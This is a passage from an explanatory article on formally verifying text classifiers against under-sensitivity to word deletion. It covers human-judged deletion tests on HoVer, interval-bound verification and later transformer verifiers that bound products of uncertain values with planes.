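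The models were nearly always right when they agreed that something was missing, but wrong in 43% of cases when they agreed that nothing was. Missing dates were the easiest to notice (63% detected) and missing adverbs the hardest (21%). On HoVer, a collection of claims that require several pieces of evidence, training on shortened evidence raised BERT's F1 score for judging sufficiency from 58 to 75 out of 100 and improved ordinary fact checking by about a point.

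This approach avoids the problem of counter-evidence because people decide how each deletion affects the correct label. It can also be stricter than requiring that confidence not rise, since the model has to change its answer. However, people must judge every deletion. Three annotators can judge a few thousand shortened texts, but not the trillion versions of a forty-word sentence, so the method can test a model but can't prove that it always meets the requirement.

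### Verification since 2020

Welbl and colleagues saw their work as a step towards verifying larger models such as the transformer BERT. No published verifier appears to have proved the non-increase requirement for any transformer since then. *NLP Verification*, a survey by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), lists nine earlier methods that give deterministic proofs for text classifiers, and describes only that of Welbl and colleagues as addressing under-sensitivity. Another of the nine, ARC, covers programmed changes to a text, which can include deletions, but it checks that the prediction stays the same. The survey's own method includes random deletions among its rewordings of a sentence, and it also requires an unchanged prediction. Certificates based on random deletion, such as those of *Text-CRS* (2023) and *AdaptDel*, likewise guarantee that the prediction stays the same when a few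 words are deleted.

Welbl and colleagues expected two obstacles with BERT. It has many layers, and interval bounds get looser with each one. It also splits some words into pieces, so deleting a word can mean deleting several tokens. A further difficulty is that BERT adds position information to each token, so a deletion changes the input for every token after it.

Attention itself is harder to verify in a deep model. In the decomposable attention model, deleting words does not change the match scores between the remaining words, so the verifier can compute them exactly. In a transformer, deleting words changes the vector of every remaining word after the first layer, because that vector includes an average over fewer words. The verifier represents these vectors only as ranges, and it has to multiply one range by another to compute the next layer's match scores.

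Verifiers for transformers have improved at this step, though for a different specification. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first such verifier, with much tighter bounds than interval propagation gives. It encloses the product of two uncertain numbers between planes. If q lies between 1 and 2 and k between 1 and 3, one possible upper plane is 3q + k − 3 and another is q + 2k − 2. Which one is tighter depends on q and k. At q = 2 and k = 1 the product is 2, and the planes give 4 and 2. At q = 1 and k = 3 the product is 3, and they give 3 and 5.

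The 2020 method always uses the same type of plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, search for the best mixture of the two types for each product. In six-layer networks, this certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as before.

Their specification still requires the prediction to stay the same when one word's vector moves slightly. The networks had one to six layers, and Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as "still at a very early stage". Deleting any combination of words changes the input far more than a small shift in one vector, and proving that confidence does not rise requires bounds with almost no error.
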